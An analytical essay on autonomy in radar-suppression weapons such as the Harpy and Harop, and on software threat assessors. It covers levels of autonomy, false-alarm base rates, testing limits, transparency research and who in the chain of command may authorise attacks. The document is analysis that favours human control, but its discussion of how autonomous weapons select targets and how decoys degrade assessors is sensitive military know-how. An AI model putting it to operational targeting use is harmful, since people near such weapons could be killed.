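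Many cases fall between a radar that a crew have detected and an area where one may appear. If intelligence officers know that a radar stands at a certain site, and a crew attack the site while the radar is silent, a human has chosen that target even though no sensor has detected it that day. In another case, the officers know only that one missile unit is hiding somewhere in a valley. Scharre and Horowitz allow a human to choose a group, as when a pilot fires several missiles at a formation of aircraft, so the radars of that unit might qualify. "Every radar of this type in the province" is much harder to call a specific group, but their definition sets no point at which a group becomes a class.

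It may help to ask whether the person who launches the weapon had evidence that these particular objects were there, and whether the weapon could reach no others like them. Both are true of a weapon aimed at the known site, and neither is true of one sent to search the province. For the valley, the answer depends on whether anyone else has a similar radar there.

Evidence also goes out of date. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a cruise missile may fly for several hours, so its controllers may have no current view of the target when it arrives. This matters more for a mobile missile unit than for a bunker. If a Harpy is launched at a known mobile radar and a different radar is transmitting nearby when it arrives, it may attack that radar instead of the one the human chose.

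CEPA, a US policy institute, defends the Harpy on the grounds that its behaviour remains predictable. It cannot learn or change its own rules, and it attacks only within an area and a range of radio frequencies that a human selected. CEPA accepts that it might still harm bystanders. The argument fairly answers the worry that the Harpy could invent new goals, but the operator can predict only what kind of signal it will attack, and has to guess what will be sending that signal, and who will be nearby, an hour or more after launch.

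### Tacit Rainbow and the Harpy family

Engineers were working on radar-hunting drones before the Harpy existed. One early American project, AXILLARY, was meant to produce a drone that would "find a radar and hit it and never come back", according to a statement quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. AXILLARY and its successors never produced a working weapon, partly because of budget cuts and partly because the designs became more complicated.

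Tacit Rainbow was a later American attempt. According to Military Periscope's *AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow anti-radiation missile*, Air Force bombers and Navy attack aircraft would have launched it to fly pre-programmed routes, as a complement to HARM. Planners would have decided where it searched, and the missile would have found its own radar, so it belongs in the same column as the Harpy. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 before production. The programme also had serious management problems, so the cancellation should not be taken as a verdict on autonomy.

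Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that militaries have been giving people back a role in choosing targets. It gives two examples. The United States never deployed LOCAAS, a munition that would have searched a wide area for targets on its own, and a newer version added a human in the loop. With the Harop, which the journal treats as the successor to the Harpy, a person selects the target and approves the attack.

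The Harpy family fits this trend only at first. IAI first showed the Harpy NG in 2016, and IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous and independent". IAI sells both the Harpy NG and the Harop, and their levels of autonomy differ at least partly for technical reasons. An operator can use the Harop's camera to identify a vehicle that is not emitting radar signals, while a radar-homing weapon can match a signal against its settings without anyone viewing an image.

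The Harpy NG is also hard to rate because its level of autonomy depends on how the operator programs it. According to Watts and Bode, an operator can designate a target and program the weapon to attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area if it fails to find the first. When used against a designated radar, it is closer to HARM, because a human chose the target. The same is true if the secondary target is a particular radar. If the secondary target is only a type of radar, the weapon switches partway through the flight from seeking a target a human chose to selecting one itself. The NG's sensor can also detect a wider range of signals than the original Harpy's, so one launch decision could cover more kinds of radar without changing the level of autonomy.

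The Harpy also breaks off an attack automatically. If the radar switches off during the dive, the weapon goes back to circling. This may be what the commander wanted, since a radar that is switched off is suppressed. But the weapon then resumes its search under the original permission, and nobody reviews whether the attack is still worthwhile.

IAI offers the Mini Harpy with either human control or full autonomy "as an option". According to Watts and Bode, the weapon might attack a transmitting radar on its own, while an operator would guide it by camera against a target that is not transmitting. The radar sensor could also point the camera at a possible target so that an operator can inspect it and approve the attack. The same airframe could therefore operate at level 10 or level 5, and a force that bought it would have to decide who may choose the mode and whether anyone may change it after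 launch.

The United States may yet acquire weapons like the one it cancelled in 1991. OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, reports a partnership to make and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US military. The agreement does not mean the military has ordered any of them, and the summary is weak evidence for anything beyond the agreement. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, so it would not necessarily prevent a purchase.

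### Automating information more than decisions

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise automating the handling of information heavily and lethal decisions only moderately. A crewed aircraft with HARM roughly fits this advice, since its sensors do most of the detecting and its crew decide whether to fire. The Harop is automated less than it could be, as its operator could accept more help in finding and recognising targets. The wingman fits the advice if the pilot confirms each target.

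The Harpy's designers cannot fully automate the handling of information while automating the decision to attack less, because a match between a signal and the stored settings both classifies the target and triggers the attack. If the classification is wrong, the Harpy attacks the wrong object without anyone having a chance to catch the error.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo support their advice with experiments, including a 2007 study by Rovira and colleagues. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. Some received a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances, and chose for themselves. Others received advice in one of three forms: all the pairings in order of priority, the computer's top three, or only its top choice. The computer was right 80% of the time in some trials and 60% in others.

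Correct advice made participants faster and more accurate, and it helped more than plain information did. Wrong advice sharply reduced their accuracy, whether it was a full ranking or a single recommendation, but wrong information did not. Wrong advice also did more harm with the 80% system than with the 60% one, so improving a decision aid can make its remaining mistakes more dangerous. This is presumably because people who rarely see an error stop looking for errors.

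The mildest form of decision advice in Rovira's study was a ranked list, like the output of software that ranks radars by danger, and it misled people about as readily as a single recommendation. Wingman designers should therefore probably treat a threat ranking as decision advice and automate it only moderately.

Classification may need the same caution. In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, participants identified and engaged targets in an air defence task. Some received information about a target's status, and others received a recommended identification. Imperfect recommendations did more harm than imperfect information. The F-16's pod proposes a type for each radar, which is closer to a recommendation than to raw information. Crews could guard better against a wrong label if the display also showed the evidence for the proposed type and the next most likely type.

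These experiments are only a rough guide to suppression. The participants worked on a ground battle or a simplified air defence task, and no enemy was trying to cause the computer's errors. Against a real air defence, errors would probably cluster at the worst moments, when decoys are flying and enemy operators are changing their signals. An average reliability of 80% might then combine long stretches of good performance with a short period of very bad performance. This strengthens the case for restraint in automating decisions. It also weakens the case for high automation in classification, because the original advice on automating information tasks depended partly on reliable software.

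Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo allowed one exception to human control, for specific tactical or safety responses that a system could carry out without permission to protect its crew. In a suppression mission, this would cover defensive measures aboard a crewed aircraft under missile attack, where waiting for permission could kill the crew. The exception is a poor argument for letting an uncrewed wingman fire first, since the wingman has no crew to save, but the case is less clear if the wingman is defending a crewed aircraft beside it.

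### Brown's four scenarios

Brown's paper on autonomous suppression dates from 2016, but Air University Press published it in 2019. He imagined four futures for the US Air Force and compared them on technical feasibility, investment risk, and likely resistance from the service and politicians.

- In "Singularity Rising", one very capable uncrewed aircraft predicts the layout of an air defence, ranks the targets and directs other uncrewed aircraft against them. An operations centre gives the signal to start.
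- In "Killer Bees", large aircraft release hundreds of small drones and thousands of tiny ones, which locate radars, check one another's reports and attack together.
- In "Raging Centaur", a fighter pilot leads several uncrewed wingmen. The software in each wingman has trained with that pilot since flight school, and a copy survives if the aircraft does not.
- In "Erewhon", which takes its name from Samuel Butler's novel about a society that rejects machines, investment in drones dries up, and crews go on flying the mission themselves with losses that the air force cannot sustain.

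In the first two of these futures, people authorise an operation and machines choose what to attack, so both would rate about 10 for the choice of target. Brown judged "Singularity Rising" the riskiest, because it needed something like human-level artificial intelligence and would take money away from crewed aircraft. He liked the low cost of swarms but thought some of the technology was still mostly conceptual. He took seriously the worry that autonomous systems might start or escalate a war faster than anyone could stop it, and expected political pressure to require human control at critical points.

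He preferred "Raging Centaur" because it could start with cheap, partly autonomous aircraft that carry weapons for a human to release, and improve from there. He recommended investing in autonomous flight and in ways for one person to control several aircraft, including restoring the $50 million that the Pentagon had allocated to the latter in 2010. Swarms could follow once this technology matured. Throughout, people would delegate as much autonomy as the situation justified.

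These are the judgements of one informed student, who described himself as an outsider to the mission and did not test them in a simulator or a war game. His technical judgements have aged worst, because his estimates of what software could do are now a decade old and, for "Singularity Rising", he relied on a forecast that supercomputers would be able to simulate the human brain by 2020. His reasons for keeping a pilot in charge have aged better, because they concern responsibility and public acceptance more than computing power.

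"Flexible levels" can still mean very different things. Brown suggests that uncrewed aircraft could attack anything that matches the signature of a mobile missile system once a commander has authorised autonomous engagement. He considers this a modest step from existing homing missiles. The step is modest if the commander authorises an attack on a radar that somebody has found, but authorising attacks on whatever the aircraft may find makes the wingman a reusable Harpy, even though Brown classes this arrangement as human control.

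### Who may change the level

Either the computer or the operator can change the level of autonomy during a mission. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo favour adaptive automation, in which the computer decides when to give more help, perhaps from signs that the operator is performing badly or from physical measurements such as heart rate. They contrast this with adaptable automation, in which the operator decides and so has one more thing to manage.

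One experiment supports the adaptive approach. Participants supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. In one condition, the computer took over identifying the aircraft's targets whenever a participant noticed fewer than half of the changes. Participants in this condition noticed more changes than those who did everything by hand or those who received help regardless of their performance. Both kinds of help reduced workload.

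The result is encouraging for sensor work, but extending it to attacks would be risky. The computer in the experiment took over identification because a person had stopped keeping up. If that person also had to approve attacks, they would be relying on the machine's labels when they were least able to question them. The trigger may also be too slow for a crew facing a missile. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge that measuring a person's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes.

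They advise letting operators set the conditions for automation before a mission, as the US Army did in an experimental system for helicopter pilots. They also want early adaptive systems to leave authority with the operator. A system could ask permission before taking over a task, or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects.

These two options give the operator either consent or a veto over changes to the level of autonomy. Either would do for steering a sensor, because the operator can take the task back. For weapons, a veto over the change is dangerous even if every attack at the old level needed consent, because after a pilot misses one announcement, attacks could go ahead without the pilot's approval.

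A sensible rule for suppression would therefore make it easier to reduce the aircraft's authority to attack than to increase it. The aircraft could reduce this authority itself at any time, for example when its sensors disagree or it leaves its assigned area. It could take over detection and navigation under conditions that the crew had agreed before take-off. Only a human with the right to authorise attacks could increase its authority to attack, and they would have to do so explicitly. Brown adds that this person must understand the situation well enough to know when to permit the increase. This is hard for a flight leader who is also avoiding missiles, so it would be safer to settle most increases on the ground and let the leader decide whether to use them. The drawback is that an aircraft that loses its link could not gain authority when it might be most useful.

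### Levels in combat

Combat reports seldom include enough detail to assign a level of autonomy. According to Watts and Bode, the Harop may have first been used in combat in 2016, when Azerbaijan reportedly used it against Armenian forces. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said that one hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. Other reports described attacks on artillery and air defences. Azerbaijan used the Harop again in 2020 to destroy Armenian air defence systems, and one of its foreign policy advisers called the weapon very effective.

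The reports do not establish that an operator selected each of these targets on a screen and approved each attack, although IAI's description suggests that one would have. Watts and Bode caution that they relied on brochures, official statements and news, that they cannot know which automated features armed forces use, and that the rules of engagement for these weapons are uncertain. The ratings in the Harop column describe the weapon's design, and an attack in 2016 or 2020 may have differed from it.

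The Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian radars and the Iranian ones around the Gulf do not rate a high level of autonomy just because no pilot was on board. If planners sent a drone to the coordinates of a fixed radar, people chose the target, even if the drone navigated the whole way by itself. If an operator steered it by video, a person both chose the target and carried out the attack. The drone would rate 10 for the choice of target only if it searched an area and attacked what it found. A photograph of the wrecked radar cannot show which of these happened.

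## What a machine threat assessor does and how its errors arise

A Harpy can dive on a radar without any person or software having worked out whether that radar endangers an aircraft. A machine threat assessor is software that tries to work this out. It may run aboard an aircraft or in a command post, and it estimates what a detected contact is, what danger it poses, to whom and how soon. Threat assessment in the strict sense is the part about danger. People often run it together with the steps before and after it, so it helps to follow one invented contact through all of them:

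- Detection: a receiver picks up a transmission from a valley.
- Identification: the transmitter is a targeting radar, and it belongs to the enemy.
- Threat assessment: the radar's missiles could reach the transport aircraft that will pass at 14:20, and nobody else flying that day.
- Target nomination: somebody proposes an attack on the radar.
- Authorisation: a commander with the power to permit the attack does so.

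A correct answer at one step does not determine the answer at the next. A radar that looks dangerous can belong to one's own side, like the American Patriot radar that an American F-16 attacked in 2003. A serious threat may never be nominated as a target, because the transports can take another route.

If a display automatically adds every contact above a certain danger score to a list of proposed targets, whoever set that threshold is nominating targets, perhaps without realising it.

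### Objects, situations and threats

Engineers often describe such software in terms of the JDL model. The initials stand for the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body whose experts drew up the model in the late 1980s. It covers data fusion, which means combining data to estimate the state of something. The model's levels separate the things that software may have to estimate:

| Level | What the software estimates | Example |
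|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals | These fragments are one transmission |
| 1 | Individual objects | The transmission comes from a targeting radar |
| 2 | Situations, meaning how objects relate to each other | The radar works with two launchers nearby |
| 3 | Threats, or more broadly "impact" | The unit could attack the transports at 14:20 |
| 4 | The state of the system itself | One of the receivers is giving poor positions |

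Five specialists who helped to develop the model tell its history in *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion. Level 3 originally covered only threats, and they broadened it so that the model would suit civilian uses too. They warn against reading the level numbers as a fixed sequence, because machine learning may go straight from measurements to a situation, and a known situation may help to identify an object. They also write that they "made it up" and do not treat the model as sacred.

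Inferring an object from its situation is useful against air defences. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, a talk to a NATO research meeting, gives the example of a missile battery. A battery's launchers and targeting radar belong together, so finding the launchers is a reason to expect a radar nearby. The same reasoning can make a mistake look confirmed. Suppose the software guesses that a site is a missile battery and labels a doubtful signal there as a targeting radar because batteries have them. If it then counts the radar as evidence of a battery, its confidence rises without any new evidence.

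Threats are harder to estimate than objects. Steinberg explains that software that identifies objects can rely mostly on physical models, such as how a vehicle moves. Situations and threats depend largely on how people behave, and the models for that are much weaker. Software also cannot work out relationships from facts about each object alone. In his example, knowing that somebody is healthy, wealthy and wise does not tell you whom they married. A good record at identifying radars is therefore weak evidence that the same software can tell which of them matter.

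### Intent and one's own plans

Steinberg adopts Little and Rogova's definition of a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. If any one of the three is zero, there is no threat. For a missile unit, capability means working equipment and a crew who can use it. Opportunity means that an aircraft will come within reach. Intent means that the crew or their commanders want to shoot it down.

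Sensors can provide decent evidence of capability, but nobody can observe intent directly. In open war, it is probably sensible for an assessor to assume that every enemy crew intends to fire, and to concentrate on the other factors. Somebody still has to decide when that assumption applies. It is a bad one near the radars of neutral countries and in the days before a war, when crews may track each other's aircraft without firing. A radar that follows a passing aircraft may be doing routine work one day and preparing an attack the next.

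Opportunity depends on one's own plans. The radar in the valley threatens the transports because their route passes it. If planners move the route, the danger goes away, although the radar has not changed. An assessor that still has yesterday's routes will rank the wrong radars first, and one that has no routes can only estimate what each radar could do to an aircraft that came near. However, if an uncrewed aircraft carries the full plan, the enemy might recover the plan from the wreck.

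The attacker's own actions also change what the enemy does. Jamming a radar may persuade its crew to shut it down, or warn them that a raid is coming. Steinberg therefore includes in level 3 the likely effects of each side's plans on the other. He even represents what one side thinks the other side thinks about it. This could matter when a radar falls silent, because its crew may have gone off duty or may think they have been found. But each extra layer adds a guess about what people think that no sensor can check, so it is better to use few layers and show these guesses to the user as assumptions.

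### What a usable assessment contains

In Steinberg's notation, a unit of information consists of a relation, the things it connects, a place, a time and a probability. "Radar A guides launcher B, in this valley, at 14:00, with probability 0.7" is one such unit. A red symbol on a map usually leaves out the time and the probability. Somebody who has to act on the assessment needs both, and some other things as well. For the invented radar, a usable assessment might contain the following:

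| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Missile unit that could attack the transports at 14:20 |
| Evidence | Signal matches a stored type; a photograph shows launchers |
| Assumptions | The transports keep to their route; the crew intend to fire |
| Confidence | 70% |
| Alternatives | Decoy, 20%; equipment not in the library, 6%; civilian radar, 4% |
| Age | Signal, 4 minutes; photograph, 19 hours; library, 3 weeks |

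Seeing the evidence lets the user apply information the software lacks, such as a report that the unit in the photograph left in the night. The alternatives matter because a confidence of 70% does not show what makes up the other 30%. If it is mostly "decoy", a mistaken attack would waste a missile, but if it is mostly "civilian radar", a mistaken attack could kill the people working there.

The assessor also has to be able to return "unknown", which means that there is too little evidence or that the evidence fits nothing on file. This is different from "harmless", and also from a 50% estimate, which may rest on plenty of evidence that points both ways. Software without this option has to label every contact, however poor the fit. The option creates work, because a person or another sensor then has to look at the contact, and an assessor that returns "unknown" most of the time is not worth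 having.

### Showing the reasoning

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should show the person working with it. They called it situation awareness-based agent transparency, or SAT. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model has three levels of information:

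1. the machine's current state, goals and plans;
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account;
3. its predictions, with the chance of success and the uncertainty.

For a threat assessor, level 1 might be the label on a contact, level 2 the evidence for the label, and level 3 what the software expects the missile unit to do and how uncertain that prediction is. These levels describe kinds of information and are separate from levels of autonomy, so a weapon that fires by itself could show none of the three kinds that a purely advisory assessor might show.

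*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) reviews tests of the model in three research programmes. In one of them, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. Participants who saw the reason without the age were less likely to accept suggestions uncritically and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, and they did not report a higher workload. Participants who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, although they trusted the program more than those who saw only the reason.

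This result weakens the case for showing how old a threat assessment is. Chen and colleagues suspect that the participants found the age hard to interpret, and it is unclear what to do about fog reported an hour ago. But leaving the age out would be a mistake for a mobile missile unit, because its position an hour ago may be useless. The display would probably work better if it stated what the age implies, for example "seen an hour ago, may have moved".

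A second RoboLeader experiment also gave participants information about the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped much, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who rated themselves as prone to complacency. Explanations may help users most when they have little other information.

Another programme asked participants to choose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles defending a base. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, the software's preferred plan was right in 63% of the scenarios. Participants who saw the software's reasoning accepted fewer wrong plans and rejected fewer right ones. In a follow-up experiment, information about uncertainty improved performance further, most clearly by helping people reject wrong plans, but they took longer to decide. The third programme used a small robot that carries supplies for infantry. Predictions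 helped people understand what the robot was doing, but information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to find out where and in what format displaying uncertainty helps.

The evidence was also thin. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched systematically for controlled experiments on transparency and ended up with 17.

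Later work has tested confidence separately from explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 simulated missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Fuller explanations made their choices faster and more accurate. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice, but this made no overall difference. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

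Tatasciore and colleagues mention an earlier study in which many pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft disagreed with all low-confidence advice. A crew who treated a threat assessor this way would ignore any real missile unit that the software identified with low confidence.

The same research group later found, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), that fuller explanations made students faster but no more accurate. When the students could choose whether to see the full explanation, they asked for it on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. The group's pooled results still favour explanations, but in some of its earlier experiments explanations mostly helped people accept right advice and did less to help them reject wrong advice. If the advice concerns an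 attack, accepting a false alarm may be the worst mistake, and explanations seem to protect least against it.

None of these tasks involved assessing an enemy who was trying to mislead the software. The experimenters also decided how often the advice would be wrong. The results therefore show how people use a stated confidence, but not whether a real assessor's stated confidence would be accurate.

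### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assessor examines 200 contacts during a mission and 10 of them are real threats. It flags 92% of the real threats and 8% of the rest. On average, it will flag about 9 of the 10 threats and 15 of the 190 other contacts, so only 9 of its 24 alarms, or about 38%, are right.

The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. This assessor classifies 92% of all contacts correctly. Its makers could honestly advertise that figure, although software that never raised an alarm would reach 95%. Most of the assessor's alarms are false because harmless contacts outnumber threats 19 to 1, so the 8% of harmless contacts it misclassifies outnumber the 92% of threats it detects.

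The share of alarms that are right is:

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, meaning the share of contacts that are real threats, h is the share of real threats that the software flags, and f is the share of other contacts that it flags. If h and f stay at 92% and 8%, the base rate changes the result a great deal:

| Real threats among 200 contacts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
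|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 92% |
| 40 | 37 | 13 | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 15 | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 10% |

The software is identical in every row. A test range where half of the transmitters imitate missile radars would resemble the first row, and a flight over a country full of harmless transmitters might resemble the last. Nobody knows the exact base rate during a mission, but a crew can often tell which row is closer.

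Finding more of the threats hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the assessor flagged all 10 threats, about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead would raise the figure to 55%. For 90% of alarms to be correct at this base rate, the assessor could flag only about one in 190 harmless contacts, and a threshold that strict would probably miss more real threats.

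An assessor with these error rates can still be useful. Its alarm raises the chance that a contact is a threat from 5% to 38%, and an unflagged contact has less than a 0.5% chance of being one. That is accurate enough for deciding where to point another sensor, but far from accurate enough for deciding what to attack. Letting the assessor answer "unknown" might also help. If it changed 14 of its 24 alarms to "unknown", and 12 of those 14 were false, then 7 of the remaining 10 alarms would be correct. The crew would have to check the other 14 contacts, including two real threats, by other means.

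A change in the base rate can also make a confidence figure wrong. A stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the results, so that about 70 of every 100 contacts rated at 70% really are threats. Suppose developers calibrate the assessor on the test range, where half of the contacts are threats and 92% of the alarms are right. If they do not correct for the new base rate, the assessor will still give its alarms a confidence of 92% on the mission, where only 38% are right. Checking the calibration in wartime is difficult because somebody has to find out afterwards what each contact really was.

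### Where the errors come from

An enemy will try to worsen the 8% in the example, which is not a fixed property of the software. Steinberg treats enemy radars as sources of information about their own identity and location, usually with no intent to deceive. Decoys and false signals are meant to deceive, and the same receivers pick them up. He concludes that a system has to estimate how far to trust each source by comparing it with all its other information. If the defender set out 20 decoys that the assessor flagged as often as real radars, they would add about 18 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are right would fall from 38% to just over a fifth. Deception can also hide a threat behind equipment that looks harmless, like Libya's civilian air traffic systems in 2011.

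Outdated data causes errors that are harder to notice, because the data behind an assessment goes out of date at different rates. A signal received four seconds ago looks current on a display even if the software is comparing it with a library entry from last year. The routes of friendly aircraft also go out of date, sometimes several times in one mission.

If software identifies equipment by choosing from a list, it may match unfamiliar equipment to the closest entry. It may do so with high confidence if the confidence score only compares the entries with each other. For example, a new radar may be far more like type A than type B without being much like either. Equipment that both sides own can lead to a different error, in which the software names the type correctly but a user wrongly assumes that it belongs to the enemy.

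Agreement between sensors is reassuring only if they do not share a fault. Suppose a second assessor, with the same error rates as the first, examines the 200 contacts. If its mistakes are independent, both will flag about 8 of the 10 real threats and only one harmless contact, so about 87% of their joint alarms will be right. If both use the same faulty library and make exactly the same mistakes, they will share all 24 alarms, and only 38% will be right, the same as with one assessor. If half of the false alarms come from a shared cause and the rest are independent, about 52% of the joint alarms will be right.

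A crew who see matching labels from two aircraft cannot tell from the labels alone whether the two assessments are independent. If the aircraft carry the same software, download the same threat library or take their position from the same satellites, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. A camera is a better check on a radio receiver than a second receiver is, unless the decoy was built to fool both. Designers could help by showing the crew which data the two assessments share.

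### What testing can establish

Suppose the assessor makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is just under 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for a test without errors is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

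Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

An error rate of 1% could still mean two mistakes on a mission with 200 contacts. The overall rate can also obscure how often the assessor misses real threats, which is the error that matters most. If only 15 of the 300 trials involved real threats, as they would at the base rate in the example, the test would reveal little about missed threats. An assessor that misses 18% of real threats would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 15. Testers need enough real threats to measure the misses and enough harmless contacts to measure the false alarms.

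The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 300 trials by replaying 10 recordings with small changes, the software may succeed on every version of a recording or fail on every version. In the worst case, the test counts as only 10 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%.

Above all, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. A test without decoys cannot set a limit on errors caused by decoys, however many trials it includes. The same is true of errors caused by equipment missing from the library or by a faulty receiver. Testers can examine each condition separately, but ten conditions with 300 trials each take 3,000 trials. They would have to repeat at least some of these after each update to the software or the library, which in wartime may be every few days.

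Separate results for each condition, with a list of untested conditions, would be more useful to a commander than an average. The average would be of little use because the enemy has some choice over which conditions the assessor operates in. A commander who knows that the assessor has never been tested against decoys can limit its role on days when decoys are likely.

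## The machine threat assessor in the chain of command

A commander can limit an assessor's role only if the assessor has a defined place in the chain of command. In most air forces that follow the American model, the chain for a suppression mission has four main positions. A senior commander sets the aims and the rules of engagement. An air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and monitors the air campaign, turns those aims into tasks for particular units. A mission commander, often a pilot in the air, runs a large group of aircraft with different jobs. A flight lead directs a few of those aircraft and decides what they do from moment to moment.

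Permission passes down this chain and information passes up. Each person knows something the others don't. The flight lead has the best view of local threats, the mission commander knows where the other aircraft are, and the operations centre has intelligence gathered elsewhere.

Uncrewed wingmen bring more people into the chain of command. In *Muharip İHA’ların İnsanlı Savaş Uçaklarından Yönetilmesi İçin Gerekli Otonomi Seviyelerinin Belirlenmesi* (2024), Kasapoğlu, Demir and colleagues proposed levels of authority for armed drones that a fighter pilot directs. The pilot, whom they call the mission leader, does roughly the flight lead's job. The drone also answers to a separate crew, on the ground or in a command aircraft, who can intervene in its systems and may include specialists for its radar and jammers.

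### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the right to decide, and a commander can delegate it to a subordinate or, within limits, to a machine. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Visser treats responsibility as a part of command that officers receive along with their authority. A machine can receive the authority to select a radar to jam, but it cannot receive responsibility, because nobody can reprimand it or put it on trial.

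Responsibility therefore stays with people. Kasapoğlu and colleagues accept this even for the most autonomous drones, because a human leader will still assign tasks, monitor them and approve some decisions. But this does not settle which person is responsible. At their highest level of autonomy for weapons, the drone announces an attack, waits for a "silence period" that planners set on the ground, and attacks if the leader says nothing.

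Suppose the planners give the flight lead fifteen seconds to stop an attack after it is announced, and the announcement comes while the lead is evading a missile. The lead has the authority to stop the attack but no realistic chance to use it. It would be unfair to hold only the lead responsible, since the planners chose the time limit and a commander accepted their plan. Responsibility should fall on the people who could have changed the outcome and knew enough to do so. For a threat assessor, they may include the officer who set the alarm threshold and the staff who approved the threat library.

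Kasapoğlu and colleagues want air forces to state before each mission what a drone may do with its weapons, and to load those limits into the drone's mission data. Recording who granted each permission would also make sense, so that investigators could look beyond the nearest pilot.

### Four roles for the assessor

An assessor can hold at least four roles in the chain.

As an **adviser**, a machine threat assessor gives its assessment to somebody who can also see the contacts. Roza's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* describes software from the aerospace company Collins that uses the threats and the friendly forces available to estimate a pilot's chance of completing a mission, and the pilot can ignore the estimate.

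As a **filter**, the machine threat assessor determines which contacts a person sees. The case for filtering is strong because a pilot's attention is already full. According to a book that Roza quotes, the F-16's main display shows 20 important pieces of information and the control stick offers about 16 choices. Directing wingmen adds to that load.

As a **subordinate**, the machine threat assessor carries out tasks a person gives it and reports on them. In 2022 a US Air Force general gave the example of a pilot ordering a drone to fly in formation, with the details already set. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* also reports that the service expected people to keep the decision to fire.

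As a **delegated decision-maker**, the machine threat assessor selects actions within the authority it has been given, without asking each time. Kasapoğlu and colleagues' scale for electronic warfare runs from 0 to 5. At level 4, a drone that detects a threat to itself or its group responds by jamming on its own, but it still needs the leader's decision to jam something that threatens neither.

The table sets out what each role seems to require. These are proposals and do not come from any air force's doctrine.

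| Role | What it may withhold | Who may overrule it | Who hears of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing, though it may rank contacts | The person it advises | That person, who may tell others |
| Filter | Contacts that fit rules a human has set | Whoever sets the rules, and users if they can open the hidden contacts | Nobody, unless somebody reviews the hidden contacts |
| Subordinate | Routine detail, but nothing that affects its orders | The flight lead and anyone above | The flight lead, before the action if there is time |
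| Delegated decision-maker | Nothing permanently, though it may report after acting | Whoever granted the authority, by changing or withdrawing it | The person who granted it, often only afterwards |

The same threat assessor can have different roles for different users. It is an adviser to a flight lead who sees every contact, but a filter for a mission commander who sees only the contacts it rates as dangerous. An air force should therefore define the assessor's role separately for each user.

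A human wingman who thinks the lead is about to attack the wrong site can say so on the radio, where other crews may hear, but a warning from a machine threat assessor may appear on only one screen. The system could alert the mission commander whenever a flight lead prepares to attack something that the assessor rates as probably civilian. It should not send an alert when the lead declines to attack, because pilots might then feel pressure to follow the machine's recommendations. The commander would soon ignore the alerts if the system sent one for every small difference.

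A real filter went into use during the 2026 war with Iran. Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) reports testimony to the US Senate by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command. His staff used AI tools to convert top secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and send it to drone operators and cockpits. He said this had taken people 20 to 30 minutes, and that a team of nine using software did it in two to three seconds. He described the humans as "on the loop".

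People can change the rules of such a process, but can hardly stop a particular message in three seconds. Lowering the classification also usually means removing details that might reveal a source, so a crew may receive a warning without the evidence behind it. The missing evidence is probably acceptable in a warning, because a false alarm only sends the crew on a detour, but it would be much harder to accept if a crew used the same message to choose a target. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft, but Military Times gives no figures.

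### One contact, up the chain and back

Consider again the invented radar in the valley, which may threaten transport aircraft due to pass at 14:20.

At 13:50, the assessor aboard an uncrewed wingman sends the flight lead the same estimate as before, 70% for a missile unit and 4% for a civilian radar.

At 13:52, the flight lead considers the report. The radar does not threaten the lead's own aircraft, so the standing permission to attack in self-defence does not apply. The lead radios the mission commander to report a probable missile site that threatens the transports and to recommend an attack. The message leaves out the 30% chance that the site is something else, so the lead has also filtered the information that reaches the commander.

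At 13:55, the mission commander consults the operations centre, which knows of no friendly forces nearby and does not want to keep listening to the radar. The commander approves an attack until 14:15, provided the site still appears to be a missile unit.

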